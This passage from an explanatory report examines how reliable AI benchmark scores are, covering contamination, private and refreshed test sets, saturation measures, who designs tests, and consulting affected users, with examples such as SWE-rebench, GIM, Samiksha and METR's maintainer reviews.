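| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 35.2% | 21.9% | −13.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.1% | 11.2% | −6.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 16.0% | 12.2% | −3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11.3% | 9.3% | −2.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.8% | 5.3% | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 32B | 4.9% | 3.2% | −1.7 |

The scores fell by up to almost half, but the models' order changed very little. The two DeepSeek models swapped places, as did Llama 3.3 and Maverick, but the gap within each pair on the fresh tasks was no larger than the variation between runs.

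Contamination may have caused some of the drop, but the fresh tasks were probably harder to pass. Programmers had removed unclear tasks from SWE-bench Verified, while the automated system may keep tasks that no one could solve from the issue alone. Such tasks lower the strongest models' scores the most, which matches the pattern in the table. The January tasks and the March and April tasks came from the same system, and only GPT-4.1's score fell noticeably between them, from 31.1% to 26.7%.

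The gaps were larger in early 2026. Aigazine's *Real-World Coding Performance Takes Center Stage* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and MiniMax M2.5, a cheaper Chinese model, scored 80.2%. On SWE-rebench's fresh tasks, they scored about 51.7% and 39.6%. Opus still led, but by about 12 points instead of 0.6. According to AI-Radar (2026), this SWE-rebench round had 48 tasks, all from the previous month.

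The next month's results show that the size of such a drop reveals little about contamination. SWE-rebench (2026) lists 65.3% for Opus 4.6 and 54.6% for MiniMax M2.5 on 57 tasks from February, and GLM-5, another Chinese model, rose from 42.1% to 62.8%. The operators had removed a limit of 80 steps and, for some tasks, begun to give models the names of the functions that the hidden tests call. With new tasks and fairer rules, Opus 4.6's 29-point drop shrank by nearly half. The test set-up affects scores on the old test too. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that scores improved significantly after a major upgrade of its set-up in February.

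A better way to check the order is to compare these results with SWE-bench Verified scores that also come from a single harness. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) gives such scores, and seven of the models it lists also appear in SWE-rebench's February results.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench, February |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 52.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 54.6% |
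| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.6% | 65.3% |
| GLM-5 | 72.8% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.8% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.4% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70.8% | 58.5% |

The two models that shared first place on the old test came last on the new one, while the other five kept their order. The comparison is rough because the two harnesses differ, and GPT-5.2 ran at high reasoning effort on one test and medium on the other. With only 57 tasks, a score near 60% has a standard error of about 6.5 points. SWE-rebench's published error margins are much smaller because they cover only variation between runs.

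The evidence against MiniMax M2.5's high ranking is fairly good, since it trailed Opus 4.6 by more than 10 points in both months, and the tasks were different each month. The evidence on Gemini 3 Flash is mixed. It scored 57.6% on the tasks from December 2025, slightly ahead of Google's larger Gemini 3 Pro, as it had on SWE-bench Verified.

### Public questions and withheld ones

A benchmark's makers can also publish some of the questions and keep the rest private. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) presents 820 problems by Meta that combine several kinds of reasoning with everyday knowledge. In one, a letter from 1955 has a ZIP code in its letterhead, which the model should identify as an error because ZIP codes did not exist until 1963. Meta published 615 of the problems and kept 205 private.

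Meta tested its first set of models before publishing anything, so the results give a clean baseline. The models' abilities on the public and private parts had a correlation of about 0.97. If a later model does much better on the public part than this relationship predicts, exposure to that part is a likely reason.

Even a correlation of 0.97 between public and private scores leaves room for small changes in rank. A model's private score would typically differ from the one its public score predicts by √(1 − 0.97²), or about 0.24, of the standard deviation in scores. If that standard deviation were 10 points, the typical difference would be about 2.4 points, even without contamination.

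The ARC Prize Foundation keeps some of ARC-AGI-3's games unpublished and ranks models on those. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% in the official test, both with harnesses that discarded its earlier reasoning. The gap may be due to the public games being easier. The official ranking uses only unpublished games, so there is no equivalent public-game ranking to show whether the order of models changes.

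### Whether private benchmarks last longer

If leaks were the main reason that top scores bunch together, private benchmarks should separate models for longer than public ones. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this difference in 60 text benchmarks. They measured saturation with the index

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is close to 1 when the top five models' scores differ little compared with SE. It was at least 0.7, which the researchers call high, for 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

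Akhtar and colleagues found no significant difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks and concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation. But only four of the benchmarks were private. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated, there is a 7% chance that four picked at random would all be unsaturated. So even if none of the four private benchmarks had been saturated, the difference would not have been significant at the usual 5% level.

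The count of 29 also depends on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, so a test with 1,000 questions is treated as having about 32. If the top scores on that test are 90% and 88%, the index is 0.94 (very high), whereas the ordinary standard error would give 0.13 (low). When they tried the ordinary formula, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, though their order from least to most saturated was much the same. Their finding that larger tests are less saturated also comes partly from the formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error.

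The study provides little evidence about contamination because its index measures how close the leading models' scores are, not how they achieved them. Leaked test material could push the top scores together if it reached every developer, or apart if it reached only one. Scores also bunch near the maximum when models have mastered the task. The results on private benchmarks suggest that scores can converge without public leaks, through better models, practice on similar tasks or both. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that repeated optimisation against a fixed test plays a part, but do not claim to have identified the cause.

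### Agreement between tests and proofs of open problems

Contamination of one benchmark raises scores on that benchmark, so it cannot explain why the same models do well on many different ones. In *Train-before-Test*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that one factor accounted for most of the variation in models' scores once every model had received equal practice. A general ability would produce this pattern, but companies that prepare their models for every popular benchmark could also produce some of it. Consistent results on new or private questions are therefore stronger evidence of general ability.

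The overall ranking of models on GIM held in most categories of problem, although some models had particular strengths, such as GPT-5.4 Pro in puzzles and Claude Opus 4.6 in reasoning about time. Patel and colleagues point out that the benchmark's design partly explains this consistency, because a typical problem requires several skills at once.

Proofs of open problems are stronger evidence of real progress, because nobody had an answer that could leak. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released the proof in November 2026. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified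 it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after several independent checks. Claude's training data surely included much of the literature on the hypothesis, but it could not have included a proof.

None of this evidence can justify a small difference in rank. A proof could show which of two models was better only if both had the same problem, expert guidance and computing time. A common factor separates strong models from weak ones more reliably than it separates two strong models. Even if the top two companies on a leaderboard have both made great progress in a year, a two-point gap between their models may come from the harness, a variant that happened to score well or a few leaked questions.

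### Keeping questions out of training data

The easiest protection is a canary string, a marker that lets developers filter benchmark text out of their training data. It works only if developers use the filter and the marker stays with the questions. Forum posts that quote a single question usually omit it, as do datasets of reworded questions like the one that put GPQA into Soofi S's training data. If a model can recite the marker, outsiders can tell that it trained on text containing it, though that text may have been a page about the benchmark with none of its questions.

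Benchmark makers can also publish the questions in an encrypted file along with the password, so that automated crawlers collect only unreadable text. This takes testers almost no effort. However, anyone can decrypt the file and post the questions elsewhere, and an AI agent with web access may be able to find the password.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a more ambitious protection, which they call a contamination-resistant dataset. When a language model reads a question, each of its layers computes numbers called keys and values for every token, and the model uses them when it writes its answer. Standard training also needs the tokens themselves. The proposal has three steps:

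1. The benchmark's makers run each question through a reference model and publish the keys and values, along with the internal state of the last token from the next-to-last layer. They publish the answers as ordinary text but not the questions.
2. A tester translates these numbers into the form that another model uses.
3. That model continues from them and writes an answer, which the tester compares with the key.

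The second step relies on evidence that different models represent text in similar ways. Any error in the translation could lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to capability. Outsiders could not use the method on closed models, because they cannot give those models such numbers as input.

The questions may also be easy to recover. In many current models, the values at each position in the first layer depend only on the token there. Anyone with the reference model could calculate these values for its whole vocabulary and match each published value to its token, unless the benchmark's makers had disguised the published values. Al-Lawati and colleagues require their proposed format to resist such reconstruction. Without that resistance, the format would still prevent accidental contamination, but not deliberate copying.

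### Replacing the questions

Replacing test problems regularly limits how long a leak can affect scores, but it takes a lot of work. Each GIM problem took about 11 hours of expert work, so replacing only the 205 private ones would take more than 2,200 hours. Automated collection takes less work but produces small batches and more faulty tasks. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports that SWE-rebench replaced its small monthly updates with a batch of 110 tasks from March, April and part of May. The larger batch cuts the standard error of a score near 60% from 6.5 points to about 4.7, but its oldest tasks are several months old when the results appear.

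New questions also make it hard to compare scores over time, because a model may score higher on an easier batch. GIM's scoring method, item response theory, offers a partial solution. It estimates a difficulty b for each question and a number a for how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. After a transformation, the expected score of a model with ability θ is

a(θ − b) + γ

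where γ corrects for how lenient the AI judge is. If some models have answered both the old and the new questions, the tester can place all the questions on one scale and compare models that answered different ones. This works only if the old questions have not leaked to the models that link the two sets, because a leaked question would look easier than it is.

Independent testers also replace whole benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists LiveCodeBench, GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and AIME 2025 among its legacy evaluations. Since October 2026, private tests and tests with withheld answers have made up 60% of the firm's index, according to EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026). Withholding only the answers protects a test less than keeping the questions private too, because a developer can pay experts to solve published questions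 and train on their solutions.

### Who can see a private test

Testing a closed model makes private questions less private, because the tester has to send them to the company's servers. Zhang and colleagues had to do this with GSM1k. They believed that companies do not usually train on such data, but they kept a small reserve of problems that no company had received. Patel and colleagues used services whose terms prohibit training on the questions, though outsiders cannot verify that a company follows such terms.

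Keeping a benchmark private also hides its faulty questions. Outsiders could inspect the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified only because the tasks were public, and a private benchmark may have just as many. Zhang and colleagues addressed this problem by promising to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three open models with different origins reached 95% on it. A fixed date lets outsiders eventually check the questions without affecting results already published.

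A company that funds a private benchmark can get access to test problems that its competitors can't see. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was supposed to be safe from contamination because its maker, Epoch AI, kept nearly all the problems private. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above earlier models. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them and that Epoch was keeping a separate set of problems to check results.

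There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by choosing the model variant that scores best or studying the problems its model fails. Rivals without access to the test could not do this. Buyers comparing o3 with other models needed to know about the arrangement when the score was published.

Tests that a company writes, runs and reports itself are the hardest to check. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 only with its predecessor on Expert-SWE, the company's internal coding test. A reader cannot judge the quality of the questions, find out how often OpenAI used them during development or see how a competitor's model would score.

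A company can make its own benchmark much easier to check by publishing most of it. Meta's GIM benchmark ranks models that include Meta's own Muse Spark. Meta withheld the results of six of the 53 configurations it tested, citing confidentiality, but it published three quarters of the problems, the evaluation code and scores for many rival models, so outsiders can repeat most of the test. For the private quarter, Meta could let an independent organisation hold the questions and run every company's models on them.

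## Benchmark scores in place of consulting the people affected

Benchmark scores could mislead a buyer even if an independent organisation wrote new questions, kept them private and ran every company's model in the same harness. No developer would have trained on the questions or chosen a variant that happened to do well on them, but the questions might have little to do with the work the model will do. Even a relevant score doesn't establish how good a model has to be before people should rely on it.

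### A finite test and a general claim

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to treating a few influential benchmarks as measures of progress towards general ability. Every benchmark contains particular tasks that particular people chose. A high score supports a claim about those tasks and similar ones, and Raji and colleagues see inferring general ability from it as a failure of construct validity.

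People can roughly agree on the range of questions a grade-school arithmetic test should sample, but they cannot do so for a test of general ability, because nobody has listed all the tasks general ability covers or settled how much each should count.

How a benchmark weights its questions can decide which model wins. Suppose 80% of a medical test is in English and 20% in Hindi. Model A gets 90% of the English questions right and 50% of the Hindi ones, and model B gets 84% and 70%. A wins overall, by 82.0% to 81.2%. In a clinic where 80% of the questions come in Hindi, B would win by 72.8% to 58.0%. Adding more questions to the test in the original proportions would make A's lead more certain but no more relevant to the clinic.

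Defining what a benchmark measures can cause similar trouble. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, give the example of mathematical ability. An engineer may want to know how accurate a model will be in one application, while a cognitive scientist may want to know how its reasoning compares with a person's. Designers should therefore choose one definition for one purpose and then check the test against it. According to Branford and Kraft, more than half of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used a contested definition or none.

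### How good is good enough

A pass mark involves a value judgement as well as a measurement. Take a health chatbot that has to decide when to send someone to a doctor. Let p be the probability that the person's symptoms are serious, M the harm of missing a serious case and F the harm of a needless trip. Sending the person is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when

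p > F/(F + M)

If a missed case is 10 times as bad as a needless trip, the chatbot should send anyone with a risk above about 9% to a clinic. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is about 2%. A benchmark can measure how often the chatbot makes each error, but not how much worse one error is than the other. A patient who would lose a day's wages to reach a clinic may consider a needless trip much worse than a company that mainly fears lawsuits would.

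A developer that consults nobody still judges how bad each kind of error is, often by picking a metric. If 1% of users have a dangerous disease, a chatbot that tells everyone they don't have it is right 99% of the time but misses every case. Anyone who ranks chatbots by accuracy alone treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad.

Consultation may reveal a conflict instead of settling it. A standard metric for speech recognition, word error rate, is the number of words a transcript adds, drops or changes, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. Suppose someone who stutters says "I I want want to go home" and the system writes "I want to go home". The error rate is zero if the reference transcript records what the speaker meant, but 29% (two words in seven) if it records every word the speaker said.

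*A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI* (Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues, 2026) reports that such clean transcripts can erase a speaker's identity as a person who stutters, and that people who stutter want more control over whether repetitions stay in. Patients with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, preferred the cleanest version. A developer that consulted only one of these groups would adopt a standard that the other rejects. Consulting both would show the developer that users need a setting for keeping or removing repetitions, and that the benchmark needs a separate score for each kind of transcript.

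### Who chooses the tests

Branford and Kraft argue that AI evaluation is a closed circle, in which the same people build AI systems, decide how to test them and benefit from their adoption. They cite an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and about Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular benchmarks.

Gaps in a benchmark affect the models as well as the scores. Training data is expensive, and collecting material about other regions does not raise a developer's score on a benchmark about Western facts, so the developer has a reason to build a model with the same gaps as the test. Researchers who work on less common languages struggle to get attention because their results do not appear on the best-known leaderboards.

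One group's choice of measure can also become the definition other researchers use. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of offensive language, scores a model's output with an automatic classifier called Perspective API. Branford and Kraft describe how researchers came to accept these scores as the standard for toxicity, despite the classifier's known biases.

Branford and Kraft borrow several concepts from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young. One is powerlessness, which here means taking part without authority over the terms. A paid annotator may label thousands of answers without a say in what the labels mean. Users depend on rankings they can neither inspect nor contest. Branford and Kraft do not blame individual researchers, most of whom want good tests, but they consider the injustice avoidable because large companies have the means to change the system.

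Law can give benchmarks still more weight. Branford and Kraft point to the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so someone has to decide what is appropriate. They want regulators to provide places where affected people can debate and contest such decisions, and to require repeated evaluation in each setting where a system is used.

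Their case is mostly conceptual. They do not compare the rankings that company-chosen and community-chosen tests would produce, and their description of many benchmarks as "largely useless" is hard to reconcile with how often models keep the same order when tested on new questions. But their argument about power depends only on the weaker claim that a test can rank models reliably on one skill and omit another that matters to people who had no say in the test.

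### What practitioners do with the scores

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight in product development or related roles, and three in policy. They included a nurse, several engineers and a venture capitalist.

All three groups used scores to compare models, but a bad score mattered more than a good one. One product researcher described colleagues working late to find out why a new version had scored worse than the last. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. In academia, beating the benchmark could be enough to get a paper published, but elsewhere a good result rarely decided anything. A software developer had never seen anyone use a benchmark to decide whether to launch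 a product.

The interviewees' main complaint was that public tests did not resemble the work they cared about. A doctoral student who studied medical AI found that multiple-choice results were a poor guide to performance in clinical settings. An engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person over time but a poor way to compare the health of two people. Some teams wrote their own tests, while one company had people read its model's outputs because the improvements it wanted were too subtle for an automatic score to detect.

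Even those who were satisfied with their benchmarks wanted people to try the models too, partly because testers who can do whatever they like find failures that the designers of a fixed test did not think of. Human judgement also remains usable after a benchmark saturates or a new kind of model makes it obsolete. And few benchmarks measure how a model and a person interact over a conversation.

But human evaluation does not necessarily involve consulting the people affected. Hardy and colleagues found that developers did most of this testing themselves, partly because paying other people was expensive. The interviews have a similar limit, because the researchers recruited participants through professional networks, referrals and social media, and nobody took part as a patient or a customer. The study is good evidence of how some professionals reason about scores, but interviewing 19 people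 is not enough to show how common each practice is.

### How companies and public bodies choose

Ganhotra writes that companies now routinely use benchmark scores to help select models, and cites a survey of 100 chief information officers. This appears to be the survey in *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, an article by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The survey supports his statement, but benchmarks played a modest role. Companies increasingly used public rankings such as Chatbot Arena as a first filter, then relied on internal tests, trials and feedback from developers and other employees. Security and cost had become more important relative to accuracy. One executive said that most models were now good enough for most tasks, so price mattered more.

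The firm's next survey, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), covered 100 senior managers at large companies. The most popular supplier varied with the task, and 81% of the companies were using or testing at least three model families. When buying AI applications, 65% preferred established suppliers where they had the option, for reasons that a two-point benchmark lead is unlikely to outweigh: trust, simpler purchasing and a better fit with existing systems.

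Andreessen Horowitz discloses that it has invested in OpenAI and that the 2026 sample was not random. The sample may overrepresent companies that are advanced in their use of AI. Both surveys also rely on managers' accounts of their own decisions, and few managers would admit to buying a model because it topped a chart.

Hardy and colleagues cite earlier work on computer purchasing, which found that governments relied heavily on standard benchmarks because they had to compare suppliers fairly and thoroughly, while private buyers could accept cheaper and less rigorous methods. A published test protects suppliers from favouritism, but it does not protect the people a public system will serve, who often cannot go elsewhere. A company can consult many of the people who will use a model by asking its employees, whereas a benefits office that asks only its staff leaves out the claimants.

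### A health benchmark built with its users

Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, describe a test of health chatbots called Samiksha, which they developed in India between June and August 2025. Microsoft Research India worked on it with Karya, an organisation that provides paid data work, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public involvement in AI. The work had five steps:

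1. Researchers interviewed representatives of five health organisations that work closely with local communities. Four of the organisations had already used chatbots. The researchers drew eight topics from the interviews, such as maternal health and care of the elderly, along with criteria for a good answer.
2. Fifteen native speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam wrote 810 questions, 270 in each language. Karya paid them and reviewed their drafts.
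3. Three models, Sarvam-M, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, answered every question with the same instructions and word limit.
4. Twenty-three native speakers judged the answers, 12 of whom had also written questions. They rated each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" for clarity, helpfulness, apparent accuracy and completeness. They also compared answers in pairs, and recorded spoken explanations of their choices.
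5. Two AI models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, judged the same answers so that the researchers could compare them with the people.

Many of the questions are unlike those in a medical exam. One writer had heard that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. Another asked what to do when older women in the family say to breastfeed a baby immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. A good answer has to address the family as well as the medicine. Well-known medical benchmarks such as MedMCQA consist of multiple-choice exam questions, which leave little room for such answers.

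The AI judges gave almost every answer close to full marks, while the people's ratings were lower and more varied. People penalised missing information, small factual errors and awkward language that the AI judges tended to overlook. Across individual answers, the two AI judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the people's ratings.

Some of that gap could be noise, because inconsistent ratings lower any correlation:

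observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one set × reliability of the other)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of ratings that is not noise. If the AI judges' reliability was 0.4 and the true correlation between their ratings and the people's was 0.5, the people's reliability would have to be about 0.17 to produce the observed correlation of 0.13. More than four fifths of the variation in the people's ratings would then be noise. A real difference in what the two groups valued is a more likely explanation for the low correlation.

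The disagreement mattered less for the ranking. On average, people and AI judges both tended to rate Qwen3 highest, Sarvam-M slightly lower and Llama lowest. In the paired comparisons, people and the AI judge Sarvam-M ranked Qwen3 first, the AI judge GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M first, and all of them ranked Llama last. Hamna and colleagues did not compare these results with the models' scores on a standard medical benchmark, so we cannot tell from the study whether such a benchmark would have ranked the models differently. The study does show that standard tests leave out many of the questions people have, and that AI judges are a poor substitute for people in judging whether an answer is good enough.

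The consultation also had gaps. The 15 question writers were between 19 and 36 years old, all but one had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly, so they don't represent people such as elderly villagers with basic phones well. Examples in the instructions also influenced them, and one about snakebites led to several questions about rat bites. Participants found it hard to judge accuracy, so a test of this kind still needs doctors to do that.

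Even in Samiksha, the technical design limited what the people consulted could change. The health organisations wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for missing details, because people often leave out important facts. But Samiksha gave each model a single reply, so a model that asked a question would probably have lost marks for completeness.

### Translating a test without native speakers

The cheapest way to cover another language is to run an English benchmark through a translation program. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) examined the result for Icelandic. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics and language technology, checked samples from 12 datasets and labelled each item valid, flawed or severely flawed.

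None of the three reviewers found a valid item among 250 from a machine-translated version of HellaSwag. Fewer than 10% of the items sampled from the Icelandic MMLU were valid. By contrast, the sample from a version of WinoGrande that people had translated and adapted to Iceland contained no severely flawed items.

Some mistakes changed what a question tested. One program had apparently replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones, so a question about Louis Pasteur became one about "Louis Guðmundsson" and lost a useful clue. In another test, whose makers had said they used only human experts, the correct answer to one question was the country Turkey, but the Icelandic option named the bird. One published item consisted of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times.

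Care makes a difference even when a model does the translating. Two groups used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to translate ARC-Challenge, a set of American school science questions, into Icelandic. In the version from the Icelandic company Miðeind, 7% of sampled items were severely flawed and 55% were valid. In the version from EuroEval, a project that ranks models in European languages, 37% were severely flawed and 20% were valid. Neither group could fix the problem that the questions were written for American students. One asks why Nevada gets so little rain, which an Icelandic teacher would be unlikely to ask on a science test.

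Ingimundarson and colleagues did not measure whether the errors changed any ranking. EuroEval marks several of the worst datasets as unofficial and does not appear to count them on its leaderboard. The reviewers often knew which tests were machine-translated, which may have made them stricter, and they agreed poorly about how serious HellaSwag's flaws were. But an Icelandic speaker can easily see the errors, and checking a few dozen items before publication would have caught many of them.

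### Comparing scores with usefulness

The clearest test of whether a score predicts usefulness is to give the same output to an automatic grader and to someone who would have to use it. METR did this with AI-written code, as described earlier, and found that maintainers' adjusted approval rates were about 24 points below the models' SWE-bench scores.

METR took 95 tasks from three projects and asked the projects' maintainers to review the changes without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The automatic score was higher than the maintainers' approval rate in all three projects. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, but they rejected others that had passed the tests because they broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the reported problem.

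Maintainers saw differences between models that had similar scores on the automatic grader. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 tasks, respectively, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker in code quality than Anthropic's models. A company that has to maintain the code for years may care more about its quality than about three extra passed tasks.

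The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The 68% baseline that METR used for its adjustment comes from only 47 human-written changes. Its standard error is therefore about 7 points, which METR's error margins do not include. A baseline of 61% or 75% would move the gap by roughly three or four points. The AI also had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise the work after a review. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and the gap may be quite different for models from late 2026.

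Automatic tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI found in its audits. METR saw little of this in its own sample, where only one of 27 tasks had a change that failed the tests but that maintainers approved.

In two other cases, scores were a poor guide to how much AI tools would help. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, at a time when the best models could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own. Hardy and colleagues cite a study of five AI tools in an American hospital, none of which met the expectations raised by their measured accuracy. The scores may still have been a fair guide to which tool was best, and METR says that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models.

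### The case for benchmarks

A developer can run a benchmark on a new version overnight and compare it with last month's version on the same questions, which no panel of users could do every day. Hardy and colleagues interviewed an academic who said that his job would be impossible without benchmarks, because everyone in the field knows that they are measuring the same thing. A public dataset can also draw researchers to a neglected problem.

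Consultation is slower and harder to repeat. Samiksha paid only 10 rupees for each question and 20 for each evaluation task. If every answer and every pair of answers counted as one task, a single round of judging would have cost about 97,000 rupees, or roughly $1,100. These sums greatly understate the effort of recruiting, training and supervising the participants, and the process covered only one subject and three languages. Hamna and colleagues consider purely human judging too expensive for tens of thousands of answers. They suggest letting AI judges sort most of the material while people check the important or risky cases.

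The people consulted also disagree with one another. One of the Indian health organisations wanted reassuring answers, even slightly optimistic ones, while another wanted complete facts with references. Community health workers preferred short replies, and patients and carers preferred longer ones. Somebody has to decide between these preferences, and a company can invite the groups most likely to agree with it.

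Branford and Kraft, who favour wider participation, warn that much of the current diversity in benchmarking is in name only. A company may include a community to enter a new market or raise an existing score, and still ignore that community's idea of a good answer. Open voting does not solve this, because voters on a site like Chatbot Arena choose between answers but do not decide what the site measures.

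### Which decisions each can inform

Most organisations need both kinds of evidence, at different stages.

| Decision | What a benchmark can contribute | What people have to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Which models to try | A cheap way to rule out weak ones | A list of the tasks that matter |
| Whether an update made a model worse | A comparison on identical questions | A view of which losses matter to users |
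| Which of several strong models to buy | Little, if the scores are close | A trial on their own work |
| What counts as a good answer | Nothing until someone has defined it | Criteria from users and those affected, and facts from experts |
| Whether a model is good enough to use | The rate of each kind of error | A judgement of how bad each error is |

Teleki and colleagues propose pairing every overall score with at least one evaluation in which the affected people decide what counts as evidence and as success. Once people have chosen the topics and criteria, a developer can turn these into a fixed test, run it on every new version, and periodically have a new group of people check a sample of the answers.

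A consultation is a formality if nothing the participants say can change the test, the pass mark or the decision to use the model. An organisation can guard against this by publishing what participants asked for, what it changed as a result and which requests it refused. It should also agree the pass mark with them before anyone sees the scores, because afterwards it will know which mark its preferred model can reach.
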